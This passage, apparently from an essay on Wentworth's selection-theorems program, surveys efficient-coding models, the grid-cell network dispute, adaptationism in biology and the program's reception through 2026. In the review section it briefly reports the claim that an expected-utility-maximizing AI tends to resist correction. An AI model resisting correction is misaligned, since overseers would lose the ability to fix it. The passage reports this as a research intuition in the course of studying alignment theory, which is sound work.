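The penalty favors *sparse* descriptions, in which only a few patterns are active. One version added log(1 + a²) for each pattern, where a is the pattern's strength. Two patterns with strengths 1 and 0 have a total penalty of 0.69. If both have a strength of 0.71, the sum of the squares is about the same, but the penalty rises to 0.81.

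Olshausen and Field took 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. They started with 192 random patterns. For each patch, the program found the pattern strengths that minimized the objective function, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns slightly. After about 400,000 patch presentations, most of the patterns looked like short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale.

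The patterns matched simple cells well but not exactly. They responded to a range of scales about 1.1 octaves wide, compared with about 1.5 for the cells, and were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells. The model also didn't explain why some simple cells respond only to movement in one direction.

Nothing in the objective refers to edges or angles. When Olshausen and Field trained the same program on artificial images made from isolated pixels or from stripes, it learned pixels or stripes instead, so with this objective, the edges came from the photographs. The objective also mattered, because a standard method that only removed correlations between pairs of strengths produced patterns spread across the whole patch, most of them unlike any known cells in the cortex.

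### Noise and the price of a spike

The best code changes if responses are noisy. Suppose other neurons can't distinguish the middle two of the four response levels. If each level still occurs a quarter of the time, the neuron carries 1.5 bits. It carries 1.58 bits if a third of the inputs produce the lowest level, a third produce the highest, and a third produce either of the middle two.

Barlow's rule of removing redundancy holds only when the signals are fairly clean. In bright light, the fly's cells do best by removing what is predictable in their inputs, but in dim light they do better by averaging signals, because repeated information helps separate the signal from the noise.

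Energy has a similar effect. Suppose the four levels correspond to 0, 1, 2 and 3 impulses, or *spikes*. Using them equally often takes 1.5 spikes on average. If we subtract one bit for the energy each spike uses, the best proportions are about 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. The neuron then carries 1.64 bits instead of 2 but uses only 0.73 spikes on average, so the information minus the energy penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.91 bits.

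*Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues, 2021) gives a related example. A model neuron either spikes or stays silent in response to a signal whose values cluster around three points, which correspond to a predator, a prey animal and a mate. If the neuron is reliable, its threshold should lie in one of the two gaps between clusters. The neuron can spike above or below the threshold, so four designs are equally good. A penalty for spiking eliminates some of them. If the neuron is unreliable, the best threshold is in the middle of the whole range, inside a cluster. Optimality therefore predicts one threshold or several, depending on constraints that researchers have to measure.

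### Do networks that track position need grid cells?

Grid cells, discovered in 2005 in a part of the brain next to the hippocampus, have been much harder to explain. Each cell fires when the animal is at any point of a regular triangular lattice that extends across the floor. The cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. *Place cells* in the hippocampus, by contrast, each fire in one or a few places with no regular arrangement.

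Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. To test whether this task explains the lattice, researchers trained neural networks to compute position from a sequence of velocities. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) found units with grid-like activity, although many of the lattices were square. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues) reported hexagonal lattices in networks whose activity could not be negative.

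*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) argued that the lattices came from other choices the researchers had made. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, activation function, training algorithm, random starting point and the form in which the network had to report its position. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimeters, but few had any grid-like units.

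Whether grid cells appeared depended mostly on the form of the output the networks were trained to produce. Networks that reported coordinates did not develop grid cells, and neither did networks whose output units were each active in a simple bump around one location. Lattices appeared only when each output had a bump surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity, and only with particular settings. This shape favors patterns that repeat at a certain distance, and the width the researchers chose for the bump determined the spacing of the lattice. Real place cells don't have these rings. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs varied sizes and several bumps each, as real place cells have, the networks still tracked position but the grid cells disappeared.

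According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues' *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Sorscher's group replied that its theory already accounted for these results. The group also disputed that the networks were so sensitive to the width of the bump, and released code in which simple bumps produced lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that those lattices were square, and that they vanished after changes to the training procedure that left position tracking intact. They added that networks trained to reproduce the special outputs can develop grids without receiving any velocities. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, had found grid-like behavior in networks trained on nonspatial tasks.

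The evidence from both sides fits the conclusion that training can produce hexagonal grids but that the need to track position is not enough to make them likely.

### A better explanation of the grid

Later work added constraints to the task. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, argue that grid cells aren't the most efficient code for position alone. A grid cell can't distinguish the many places where it fires, and neither can the other cells in its module. If the only aim were to encode position, breaking up the regular pattern would be better.

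The pattern is useful for updating position. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is the one whose lattice is shifted one step north, wherever the animal is. If the cells fired at irregular locations, the brain would have to learn a separate update for every combination of active cells.

Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best codes with and without requiring a single rule for each movement to work at every position. They also compared two objectives. One keeps rewarding the code for separating positions that are already easy to distinguish, and the other stops once they are far enough apart. The results below are for the case where neurons are scarce.

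| Objective | Encode position only | Also allow simple updates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding extra separation | Place cells | One grid module |
| Stops when positions are distinct | Cells that fire in several irregular places | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, place cells are best in all four cases. So the lattice depends on the task, the limit on neurons and exactly how the objective rewards accuracy, and a theorem that specified only the task would not predict it.

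The circuit itself also provides evidence. An older model of path integration requires cells that respond to both position and direction of movement and that connect to grid cells one step further along. Dorrell and Whittington report that recordings show both the cells and the shifted connections. But standard trained networks seem to do the job differently. They split the problem into separate directions and track each with cells that fire in parallel bands, and they can still track position without their grid cells. Evolution and gradient descent apparently produced different mechanisms for the same task, so predicting structure from the objective alone may fail.

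Even so, no model that starts from an objective yet explains all the main features of grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington agreed with reviewers that they had overstated how clearly experiments link grid cells to path integration.

### Choosing the objective after seeing the answer

Researchers already knew what grid cells looked like when they trained these networks, so they could try different outputs, penalties and settings until the right pattern appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells in advance. A theoretical model did predict before 2005 that cells would fire in a lattice, but a square one.

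The four-level neuron shows how easily an extra cost can make a theory fit. With levels in proportions 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the neuron wastes over a third of its capacity. Suppose the levels are 0 to 3 spikes, and we score the neuron by the information it carries minus 1.6 bits per spike. The best proportions become 0.68, 0.22, 0.07 and 0.02, and the same neuron achieves more than 99 percent of the best possible score. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) notes that one can restore optimality by assuming a hidden cost, although evolution doesn't guarantee an optimum.

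Sometimes the extra penalty is real, since spikes use energy. To find out whether it is, researchers have to measure it independently or use the same penalty to predict something else. For example, many receptive fields in the visual cortex differ from the sparsest possible ones. Młynarski and colleagues suggest this may be because cells must draw on inputs from a small area. That is plausible, but a theory with an adjustable preference for small areas will naturally fit more cells than one without it.

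A reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's article objected to models that try to establish what grid cells do while also searching for settings that produce grid cells. The reviewer argued that when both the function and the settings are free, the search is biased toward confirming the proposed function. Dorrell and Whittington disagreed. They consider the settings part of the theory, and a model that works only within a narrow range of settings to be a theory restricted to that range.

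Their answer is fair when a model's settings correspond to something measurable in the brain, but less convincing when the setting is an artificial output shape that no known cells have. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the underlying difficulty: many objectives can have the same solution, and one objective can have many. A match between a network and a brain therefore doesn't identify what evolution selected for, and even the right objective may predict the wrong cells.

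### Testing for optimality

Młynarski and colleagues proposed replacing the question of whether a system is optimal with a measurement of how strongly its parameters favor high performance. They assign each possible setting θ of a neuron's parameters a probability

P(θ) = e^(β × U(θ)) / Z

where U(θ) measures how well the neuron performs with that setting, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, every setting is equally likely and there is no sign of optimization. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best settings. The test compares how well the recordings fit the most suitable positive β with how well they fit β = 0.

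Suppose a neuron's threshold could have ten positions, and only one is optimal. A single neuron with the optimal threshold is weak evidence of optimization, because this would happen by chance one time in ten. If two independent neurons both have it, the chance is one in a hundred. But a researcher who thought a hundred positions were possible would find one neuron just as convincing. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many positions the researcher assumes are possible, and Młynarski and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of parameters and their range can affect the inference.

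The method was tested on simulated populations of 64 neurons. For a strongly optimized population with a true β of 12, the estimate was 12.8. For another population, whose parameters were tightly clustered around settings that performed poorly, the estimate was close to 0. The method can therefore distinguish neurons that are optimized for the proposed objective from neurons that are merely similar to each other.

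It can also estimate an unknown penalty, such as the penalty per spike, at the same time as β. This makes the adjustment of the objective explicit, though it doesn't remove the problem. A single penalty that has to fit all 64 neurons is much harder to abuse than a separate one for each neuron. Even a high β would not prove that selection favored the proposed objective, because neurons shaped by a different objective might also score well on this one.

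### Prediction scores

Qiu, Klindt and colleagues (2023) reported in *Efficient coding of natural scenes improves neural system identification* that efficient coding helped them build better models of neurons' responses. This supports the theory only modestly. Młynarski and colleagues expect an optimality theory to help with such estimates even if it isn't exactly right, as long as it captures some of the regularities in the data.

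*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, a 2024 review, makes the stronger claim that if a model optimized for a task develops a feature found in the brain, this is a compelling argument that the feature helps with the task. The grid-cell dispute suggests that, for this argument to hold, the feature must not already be built into the training target and should become rarer when researchers remove the demand it supposedly meets.

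A high score for predicting neural recordings cannot replace such a test. In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues found that networks trained with the ringed outputs could predict activity in the mouse brain region that contains grid cells almost as well as recordings from other mice could. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that such networks had few grid cells, all with the same spacing. They noticed that networks whose activity varied in more independent ways got higher scores, perhaps because the statistical fit had more signals to combine. Other groups then found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. A fairer comparison would include networks with equally varied activity that had been trained on an unrelated task.

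## The adaptationism debate: inferring structure from selection in biology

Biologists apply the reasoning behind efficient coding to every part of an organism, not only to neurons. They ask what a trait is good for, work out what the best version would look like, and credit natural selection if the real trait matches. *Adaptationism* is the view that selection deserves this central place in the study of evolution, and biologists have argued about it for decades.

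The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, blamed part of the trouble on a failure to separate three positions:

- *Empirical adaptationism* is a claim about nature. Selection is so powerful and widespread that one can largely predict the results of evolution from selection alone.
- *Explanatory adaptationism* is a claim about what needs explaining. The apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology, and selection answers it.
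- *Methodological adaptationism* is advice. Biologists should begin by looking for good design.

Any of these can be right when the others are wrong. According to Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and chance. This counts against empirical adaptationism, but Richard Dawkins could accept it. He mainly wants to explain things like eyes, and selection may build those even if it accounts for only 1 percent of genetic change. George Williams explained many traits by selection but warned biologists not to call anything an adaptation unless they had to.

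A selection theorem about real systems needs something like the empirical claim to be true, at least for the systems and structures it covers. We can know that selection explains the eye without knowing whether it shaped some unfamiliar organ, and we can't predict what we will find from advice about where to look first.

### Spandrels

The best-known attack on adaptationism is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, which Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published in 1979. They accused their colleagues of dividing an organism into traits and proposing a use for each, as if selection had shaped it separately. On their account, if a trait is worse than it could be, biologists call it a compromise between competing demands, and if the evidence goes against a proposed use, they propose another. This procedure can never lead to the conclusion that a trait has no use, so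 biologists' success in finding uses is poor evidence that selection shaped every trait.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's experiment on mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterward. The resident males attacked it most the first time. Barash concluded that they guard hardest against rivals when a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds might just have learned that the stuffed one was harmless. Other researchers hoped to confirm the result in a related species but failed.

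Gould and Lewontin also doubted that every feature we have a word for is a separate product of selection. The human chin, for instance, may simply result from two parts of the jaw growing at different rates. They called such by-products spandrels, after the tapering triangular spaces under the domes of St Mark's in Venice. A dome that rests on four round arches leaves gaps at the corners, and the artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that the spaces seem designed to hold them. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who defended adaptationism, later objected that the builders could have filled the corners in other ways. He was right about the building, so one has to know the alternatives before calling a feature unavoidable. The hexagonal lattices that appeared in networks only when researchers chose a particular output shape look like spandrels too.

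The structure that evolves also depends on history. Lewontin pointed out that the Indian rhinoceros has one horn, while the African species have two. Horns may well be useful for defense, but there is no reason to think one horn works better in India and two in Africa. The ancestors could have started from slightly different forms, so that the same selection led to different numbers of horns.

Gould says in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he wrote nearly all of the paper, and that it was aimed at the idea that selection is responsible for everything about the form of organisms, not at selection itself. But Queller (1995) dismissed it as a "rhetorical programme" in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the paper attacks the empirical claim and the methodological advice. It does little to challenge the explanatory claim, because someone can agree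 that chins and horn numbers need no adaptive story and still think that only selection explains eyes.

### How long should a dung fly copulate?

John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into evolutionary biology, answered that critics had misunderstood what optimality models are for. He and Geoff Parker set out this defense in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (Parker and Maynard Smith, 1990). An optimality model predicts an animal's behavior from assumptions about which options the animal has, what it gains from each, and how offspring inherit the behavior. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The biologist assumes throughout that nature is optimal, so the model does not test that.

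Parker's work on yellow dung flies is the standard example. Females come to fresh cow dung to lay eggs and usually arrive carrying sperm from earlier matings. Parker irradiated some males so that the eggs they fertilized would not hatch, which let him work out which male fathered which eggs. The last male to mate fertilized about 80 percent of the eggs on average. He fertilized more if he copulated for longer, but each extra minute added less than the one before, so at some point he does better to leave and look for another female.

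Suppose, in round numbers, that a male spends 160 minutes finding and guarding each female, and fertilizes a share 1 − e^(−t/16) of her eggs if he copulates for t minutes. His rate of success is that share divided by 160 + t.

| Copulation time | Share of eggs fertilized | Clutches' worth of eggs per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 71% | 2.38 |
| 36 minutes | 89% | 2.74 |
| 42 minutes | 93% | 2.76 |
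| 60 minutes | 98% | 2.66 |

These round numbers give a best time of about 42 minutes, which a simple model of the real flies also predicted. Males actually take about 36 minutes (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020, *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*).

The table also shows that a male in this example who leaves after 36 minutes loses less than 1 percent of his success. The model therefore gives good reason to expect a time of about 40 minutes, but hardly any to expect exactly 42. Parker's history of the work, *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*, describes the observed time as "in the general area predicted".

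Later models did better by adding facts about the flies. Small males copulate for longer than large ones, which the theory explains by their slower sperm transfer and the longer time they take to obtain another female. But an early model predicted much longer times for the smallest males than biologists observed. It assumed that a male's sperm directly pushes out what the female has stored. Tissue studies and isotope labeling showed that the sperm first enters a separate chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts carry it into storage. The corrected predictions came close to the observed times for males of every size. The correction is convincing because researchers had independent evidence for it.

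But the defense shares a weakness with efficient coding, since biologists can keep the assumption of optimality whenever observations don't match the model by adding a constraint. Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists seldom need that assumption in full. They usually intend only to represent selection's effect on the outcome correctly, and they allow for other influences. This is reasonable for someone studying flies, who can time them and look for what the model left out, but someone predicting the structure of an unbuilt AI system has no observations to correct the model with.

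### Putting adaptationism itself to the test

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, wanted to test what Maynard Smith and Parker had assumed. Their test uses a "censored" model of a trait, which includes selection and leaves out most other influences. If it predicts the trait about as well as a model that includes everything, adaptationism is right about that trait. If this is true for the great majority of traits, adaptationism is right in general.

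Brandon and Rausher, in *Testing Adaptationism*, called both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". They objected, among other things, that the test favors selection, and Godfrey-Smith agrees. Suppose a model with only selection and a model with only chance both fit the colors of an island's snails. Under Orzack and Sober's main statement of the test, this result would count as support for adaptationism, although the evidence doesn't favor selection over chance. Godfrey-Smith would instead compare models of similar complexity, some of which use their parameters for selection and others for chance or development.

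Godfrey-Smith also disagrees with Orzack and Sober about what should count as a failure of adaptationism. Some populations settle into a stable mixture of two behaviors because each does better when it is rare. Orzack and Sober count this against adaptationism because the individuals don't all have one optimal behavior, but Godfrey-Smith does not, because selection still explains the mixture.

Even a fair test leaves the problem of choosing which traits to test. Nobody has a complete list of traits to sample from, and an eye could count as one trait or as fifty. Models of this kind also assume a great deal. A model of what ratio of sons to daughters a wasp should produce, for example, assumes that insects exist and reproduce sexually.

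Wasps that breed inside figs show how hard it can be to judge an optimality model of even one trait. If a single mother lays her eggs in a fig, her sons compete only with each other for mates, so she should produce just enough of them to fertilize her daughters. In the simplest version of the theory, the best share of sons with n mothers is (n − 1)/2n, which is 25 percent for two mothers and 40 percent for five. According to *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Herre, Machado and West found that the predictions for fig wasps are right in direction but seldom in their exact numbers. They argued that one can't interpret such a result without also testing the model's assumptions. One such assumption would be that a mother can tell how many others have laid eggs in her fig.

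### When the fittest type can't take over

Inheritance can prevent selection from spreading the fittest type, even in an unlimited population with unlimited time. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and S, and everyone inherits one copy from each parent. Fitness is 0.9 for people with two copies of A, 1 for people with one of each, and 0.2 for people with two copies of S. The sickle-cell gene follows this pattern where malaria is common, because one copy protects against malaria and two cause a serious disease.

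Let p be the share of all copies that are A, and q the share that are S. If people mate at random, a copy of A finds itself paired with another A with probability p and with an S with probability q. The average fitness of each version is therefore

A: 0.9p + 1q

S: 1p + 0.2q

Selection stops changing the shares when 0.1p = 0.8q, which gives p = 8/9 and q = 1/9. About 79 percent of newborns then have two copies of A, 1 percent have two copies of S, and only 2 × 8/9 × 1/9, or about 20 percent, have one of each, the fittest combination. A prediction that the fittest combination would become universal would therefore be wrong for about four newborns in five.

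The fittest type has two different versions of a gene, and it can't take over because each parent passes on only one. Even if both parents are of this type, only half of their children will be on average. A mutation that put both versions on one chromosome could let a parent pass them on together, and selection would favor it. But as Sober had pointed out in earlier work, a mutation doesn't become more likely to arise because it would be useful. Gradient descent avoids this obstacle because it doesn't mix genes from two parents.

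### Mutations that chance removes

A useful mutation usually disappears before selection has much effect on it. It begins as a single copy, and its carrier may die young or have offspring that inherit only the other version of the gene. Suppose each copy of the ordinary version leaves an average of one copy in the next generation, and each copy of the new mutation leaves an average of 1.01, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution. The chance that the first copy of the mutation leaves none is e^(−1.01), or 36.4 percent, compared with 36.8 percent for a mutation with no advantage.

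Let x be the chance that the mutation eventually dies out. This happens only if the line descended from every one of its copies dies out, which for this kind of random variation gives

x = e^(1.01(x − 1))

Besides x = 1, the solution is x ≈ 0.98. So a mutation with a 1 percent advantage disappears about 98 percent of the time, however large the population is. But the mutation arises more often in a large population. If it arises separately a hundred times, the chance that at least one copy's line survives is about 86 percent.

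Chance can also make harmful mutations universal, and the geneticist Michael Lynch has built a theory of complexity on this. In a breeding population of 10,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 per copy becomes universal about 81 percent as often as a mutation with no effect, but in a population of a million it practically never does. Animals and plants have much smaller populations than bacteria, so Lynch argues that their genomes accumulated slightly harmful additions that selection was too weak to remove. These include introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes and have to be cut out of the cell's working copies. Some of the additions later became useful, but on this account their usefulness doesn't explain why they spread.

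Under the theory, specialized parts can even arise without selection for specialization. Suppose a gene works in both the brain and the liver, and an accident duplicates it. One copy can then stop working in the liver without harming the animal, because the other still works there. If the second copy later stops working in the brain, the animal has a brain gene and a liver gene, and needs both. A biologist who found them might easily conclude that selection had favored a division of labor. This possibility makes it harder to infer from a system's separate parts that selection favored modularity.

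Kenneth Whitney and Theodore Garland criticized Lynch's evidence in 2010, objecting that related species resemble each other and so can't be treated as independent data points. When they allowed for shared ancestry, the data no longer supported the association between population size and genome complexity. Lynch disputed their statistics. They disagree about how much of the complexity in real genomes arose the way Lynch proposes. The mathematics of small populations is not in doubt, and neither side denies that selection produced eyes.

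### Grafen's maximizing organisms

Field biologists often describe animals as if they were trying to maximize their reproductive success. Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist at Oxford, set out to justify this description with proofs, in a project he called Formal Darwinism. The project is probably the closest thing in biology to Wentworth's program.

Grafen connected the mathematics of how selection changes gene frequencies with the mathematics of an individual that has a set of possible strategies and a quantity to maximize. One of the links he proved is that if selection is not changing any gene frequencies, and no other strategy in the set would spread if introduced, then every individual is already using the best strategy.

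The example with fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2 shows how much the second condition matters. Gene frequencies have stopped changing, but most individuals are not the fittest type. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a gene that gave all its carriers a fitness of 1 would spread. But if no such mutation arises, the population can keep the same gene frequencies forever.

Critics including the philosophers Samir Okasha and Jonathan Birch have objected that the links don't show that evolution moves populations toward the state in which everyone maximizes. Birch concluded in 2016 that it may be a mistake to look for a universal principle of maximization justified by theory alone. He suggested finding principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. Grafen was more concerned with justifying the language of purpose than with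 proving that populations reach an optimum, so the criticism doesn't undermine his whole project. But it does mean that his result lacks the prediction a selection theorem would need. His result is also purely about behavior, as the coherence theorems are.

### Sharks, dolphins and trained networks

Convergent evolution provides some of the best evidence for empirical adaptationism. A dolphin is much more closely related to a cow than to a shark, but it has the body shape of a shark. Godfrey-Smith uses such cases to test how strong selection is, by asking whether a species resembles its relatives or unrelated species that live as it does, for a given kind of trait. The test doesn't require calculating an optimum, so it avoids many of the arguments about constraints.

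*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) proposed using convergence to find selection pressures strong enough to shape advanced AI as well. It describes selection theorems as an abstract, simplified view of convergent evolution, applied to agency. Each case of convergence has an *attractor*, such as the streamlined body, and a *basin*, the range of starting points and ways of life from which selection leads there. Squid hunt in open water, as many sharks do, but they have no backbone and didn't end up shaped like sharks. Anyone who predicts that AI will converge in this way therefore has to show that AI systems are inside the basin, and Kulveit and Hadshar admit that its edges are often hard to find.

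They report that eyes or similar organs may have evolved hundreds of times, and multicellular life at least 11 times. These counts include only successes. To judge how strong the pressure was, we would also need to know how many lineages faced similar conditions without evolving the trait. A single origin is also ambiguous, because the first lineage to evolve a trait may have left no room for a second, as a comment under a related post, *Contingency*, acknowledges.

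Agency is a less encouraging case for the program than eyes. Kulveit and Hadshar note that many animals behave somewhat like agents, but that predicting what most of them will do also requires knowing a lot about their instincts and habits. They guess that more coherent behavior requires more information processing, and that the benefit to the animal is often too small to justify it. They also suggest that intelligence may have evolved through competition to understand other members of a social group. A commenter objected that octopuses are intelligent but mostly solitary.

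Species that look alike on the outside can also differ internally. Dolphins resemble sharks but breathe with lungs instead of gills. Octopus and human eyes both have a lens, but the nerve fibers run behind the light-sensitive cells in octopuses and in front of them in humans. Selection for good vision produced similar optics but different wiring, and wiring is the kind of structure Wentworth wanted to predict.

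Finally, the origins have to be separate. Hooves are common, but Kulveit and Hadshar point out that hoofed animals inherited them from a common ancestor, so their number shows only that hooves do no great harm. Many language models similarly share an architecture and much of their training text. If two of them contain the same structure, they may be more like two hoofed species than two species that evolved eyes separately.

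A later post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, applies the distinction to concepts. Image classifiers usually label apples as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, and the changes needed to fool them began to make sense to people. For example, the changes that made a classifier label an elephant as a dinosaur turned the elephant green and gave it spikes. The post concludes that networks trained on internet images can converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their architecture treats different scales consistently.

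One commenter replied that the most important pressures are nearly universal, since every learner has to predict well and save time and memory. But the ordinary classifiers were under some pressure to do both, and they still learned concepts that differed from ours.

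## How the program's progress has been judged, 2021–2026

When Wentworth wrote *The Plan* at the end of 2021, his median guess was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, was 10 to 15 years away. He gave his research plan a better than even chance of working before then.

In the first post, Wentworth set standards that one can use to judge the program. Its theorems should have assumptions general and realistic enough to apply to real systems. They should describe an agent's parts and how the underlying system implements them. Researchers should also be able to combine partial results until a few fundamental theorems cover most of the subject.

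*The Plan* explains why Wentworth wanted theorems. Researchers could study modularity by training many networks, measuring how modular each one is and fitting a curve to the results. Wentworth expected such a curve to work until an engineer built a system unlike the networks in the sample. A proof would show which conditions modularity depends on, so researchers could adapt the proof to the new system.

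### Reviews of the first post

LessWrong users hold a yearly review of older posts. The voting results for 2021 came out on February 1, 2023, and Wentworth's post, which two users had reviewed, made the site's "Best of LessWrong" list for 2021.

DragonGod called selection theorems the most promising approach in agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents. The main argument was that if more optimization makes a property more likely, the property becomes more reliable as AI systems become more powerful. Behavior in the limit is also often easier to analyze than intermediate stages. For example, one can compare two sorting methods on very long lists without knowing anything about the computer.

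But a result that holds in the limit may not hold for a particular system. For a list of n items, a method that takes 1,000n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps only if the list has more than 1,000 items. Someone checking a particular AI system needs to know whether it is past the point where the result applies. DragonGod's example of a safety result, the claim that an agent maximizing expected utility will tend to resist correction, was also negative and informal. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, considered the claim a research intuition rather than a theorem.

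The other reviewer, Vika, liked the practical advice and the rigorous way of thinking about *inductive biases*, a training method's tendencies to find some solutions rather than others. Vika thought the program was one of the most useful directions in alignment theory because it applies directly to machine learning.

Thomas Kwa, who had offered the bounty on agent-like structure, commented later, probably around the end of 2023. He valued the post for showing that any argument about coherence should end in a claim about selection. But he had seen little research on selection theorems in the previous couple of years, and no good applications of related work on inductive biases. He wondered whether the program was too hard for the field at that point. The lack of applications counts directly against Vika's earlier praise for what the program could be applied to.

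The site's index of posts on selection theorems supports Kwa's impression. As of June 2026, it listed 5 posts from 2021, 8 from 2022 and only 7 from later years. The index omits Altair's formalization of the agent structure problem, so it is incomplete. But four of its five posts from 2024 and 2025 explain results from outside the program. Two cover a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt on causal world models, and two cover the internal model principle, a 1970s result in control theory.

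Rohin Shah had reservations about the program's focus. He preferred to study particular paths to AGI because he didn't expect a theorem to show that AI will cause a catastrophe assuming only that the AI is intelligent. Researchers who study today's language models are following one such path and can experiment on real systems. DragonGod would answer that their findings may not apply if AI development takes a different path, while a sufficiently general theorem still would.

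### Wentworth's yearly plans

In *The Plan*, Wentworth put abstraction first and selection theorems second, and expected to "ride that train most of the way to the destination". He also predicted that within about five years, or by around the end of 2026, alignment researchers would know which questions to ask and have the tools to answer them.

Wentworth's emphasis soon moved away from selection theorems. The description of Filan's May 2022 interview with him presents his plan as "understanding agency via natural abstractions", with selection theorems as one topic among many. *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) doesn't mention them. It reports that theory had gone faster than Wentworth expected and practice slower. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of the year, but this "basically didn't happen". An attempt on the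 Game of Life, a simulation of cells that switch on and off, mostly failed, though a more limited one on an image-generating network went well. Conferences and training new researchers had taken up much of his time.

The update also gives his private estimate from 2021 that the whole plan would take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for making the theory work in practice.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) names natural abstraction as the main focus because so many approaches to alignment get stuck on it. One of its questions is which structures in an environment a wide variety of trained or evolved systems will use as concepts, and when and why. Answering that would take a selection theorem, so the shift from selection theorems to natural abstraction was partly a change of name.

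At the end of 2024, in *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent. The 2021 figure was the chance of his plan working in time, so the two aren't strictly comparable. He and David Lorell thought they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel on track. They now expected help from fewer people on narrower projects, whereas in 2021 he had advertised the program as something many newcomers could join.

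*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the latest in the series, never uses the phrase "selection theorem". Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a major foothold, but they don't know what the next one will look like and describe the search for it as "wide open, very exploratory". Under the 2021 schedule, the core concepts would have been ready by about the end of 2024. Wentworth and Lorell also concede that natural latents may show which variables belong in a high-level law, but not the law itself. For a gas, the theory might identify pressure, volume and temperature without giving the law that relates them.

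The update divides the remaining work into two parts. The first is to start from the physical world and work out which summaries suit it. The second is to start from minds and look for general laws about how training or evolution imprints patterns from the environment on a system. The second part is close to the question Wentworth asked in 2021, and he and Lorell understand it less well than the first. Wentworth no longer presents selection theorems as the way forward, but his plan still needs something very similar.

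### Who does the work now

Altair's group, Dovetail, has stayed closest to the original question about agent structure. Alfred Harwood and José Faustino, who wrote three of the index's 2025 posts, worked with Altair on the 2026 calculation of how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment.

The program's clearest academic descendant is a paper by Nayebi, of Carnegie Mellon University, who credits Wentworth's 2021 post for the style of argument. For the technical content, Nayebi started from a question left open by Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which he answers, and drew on older work in statistics and machine learning about bets and predictions. The citation of Wentworth's post is good evidence that its framing was useful, but weaker evidence that the theorems depended on it.

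Nayebi discusses a series of papers, starting in 2023, in which Bennett reaches related conclusions using a different framework and further assumptions. Bennett argues that successful adaptation favors systems that distinguish their own interventions from what they merely observe.

Shallow Review's *Theory*, a survey of theoretical work on AI safety, lists ten papers under agent foundations and ten under natural abstractions, but has no entry for selection theorems. Another of its headings, "behavior alignment theory", covers attempts to prove what properties powerful systems will have. A newcomer could therefore work on Wentworth's question without coming across his term "selection theorems".

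Prizes for specific results have been small. After Kwa's bounty, Wentworth's posts from spring 2025 offered $500 for one problem about natural latents and $500 plus $500 for another. Much of the other work has come through programs for newcomers, including AI Safety Camp, which hosted the modularity project and Altair's team.

### What training can reach

Perhaps the most serious objection to the program is that theorems about good solutions may not describe the solutions that training finds. Wentworth and Lorell think that singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably needed to understand how networks learn. A commenter on the 2025 update replied that singular learning theory describes an idealized learner that in effect tries every possible setting of the parameters, while gradient descent and evolution explore only small neighborhoods.

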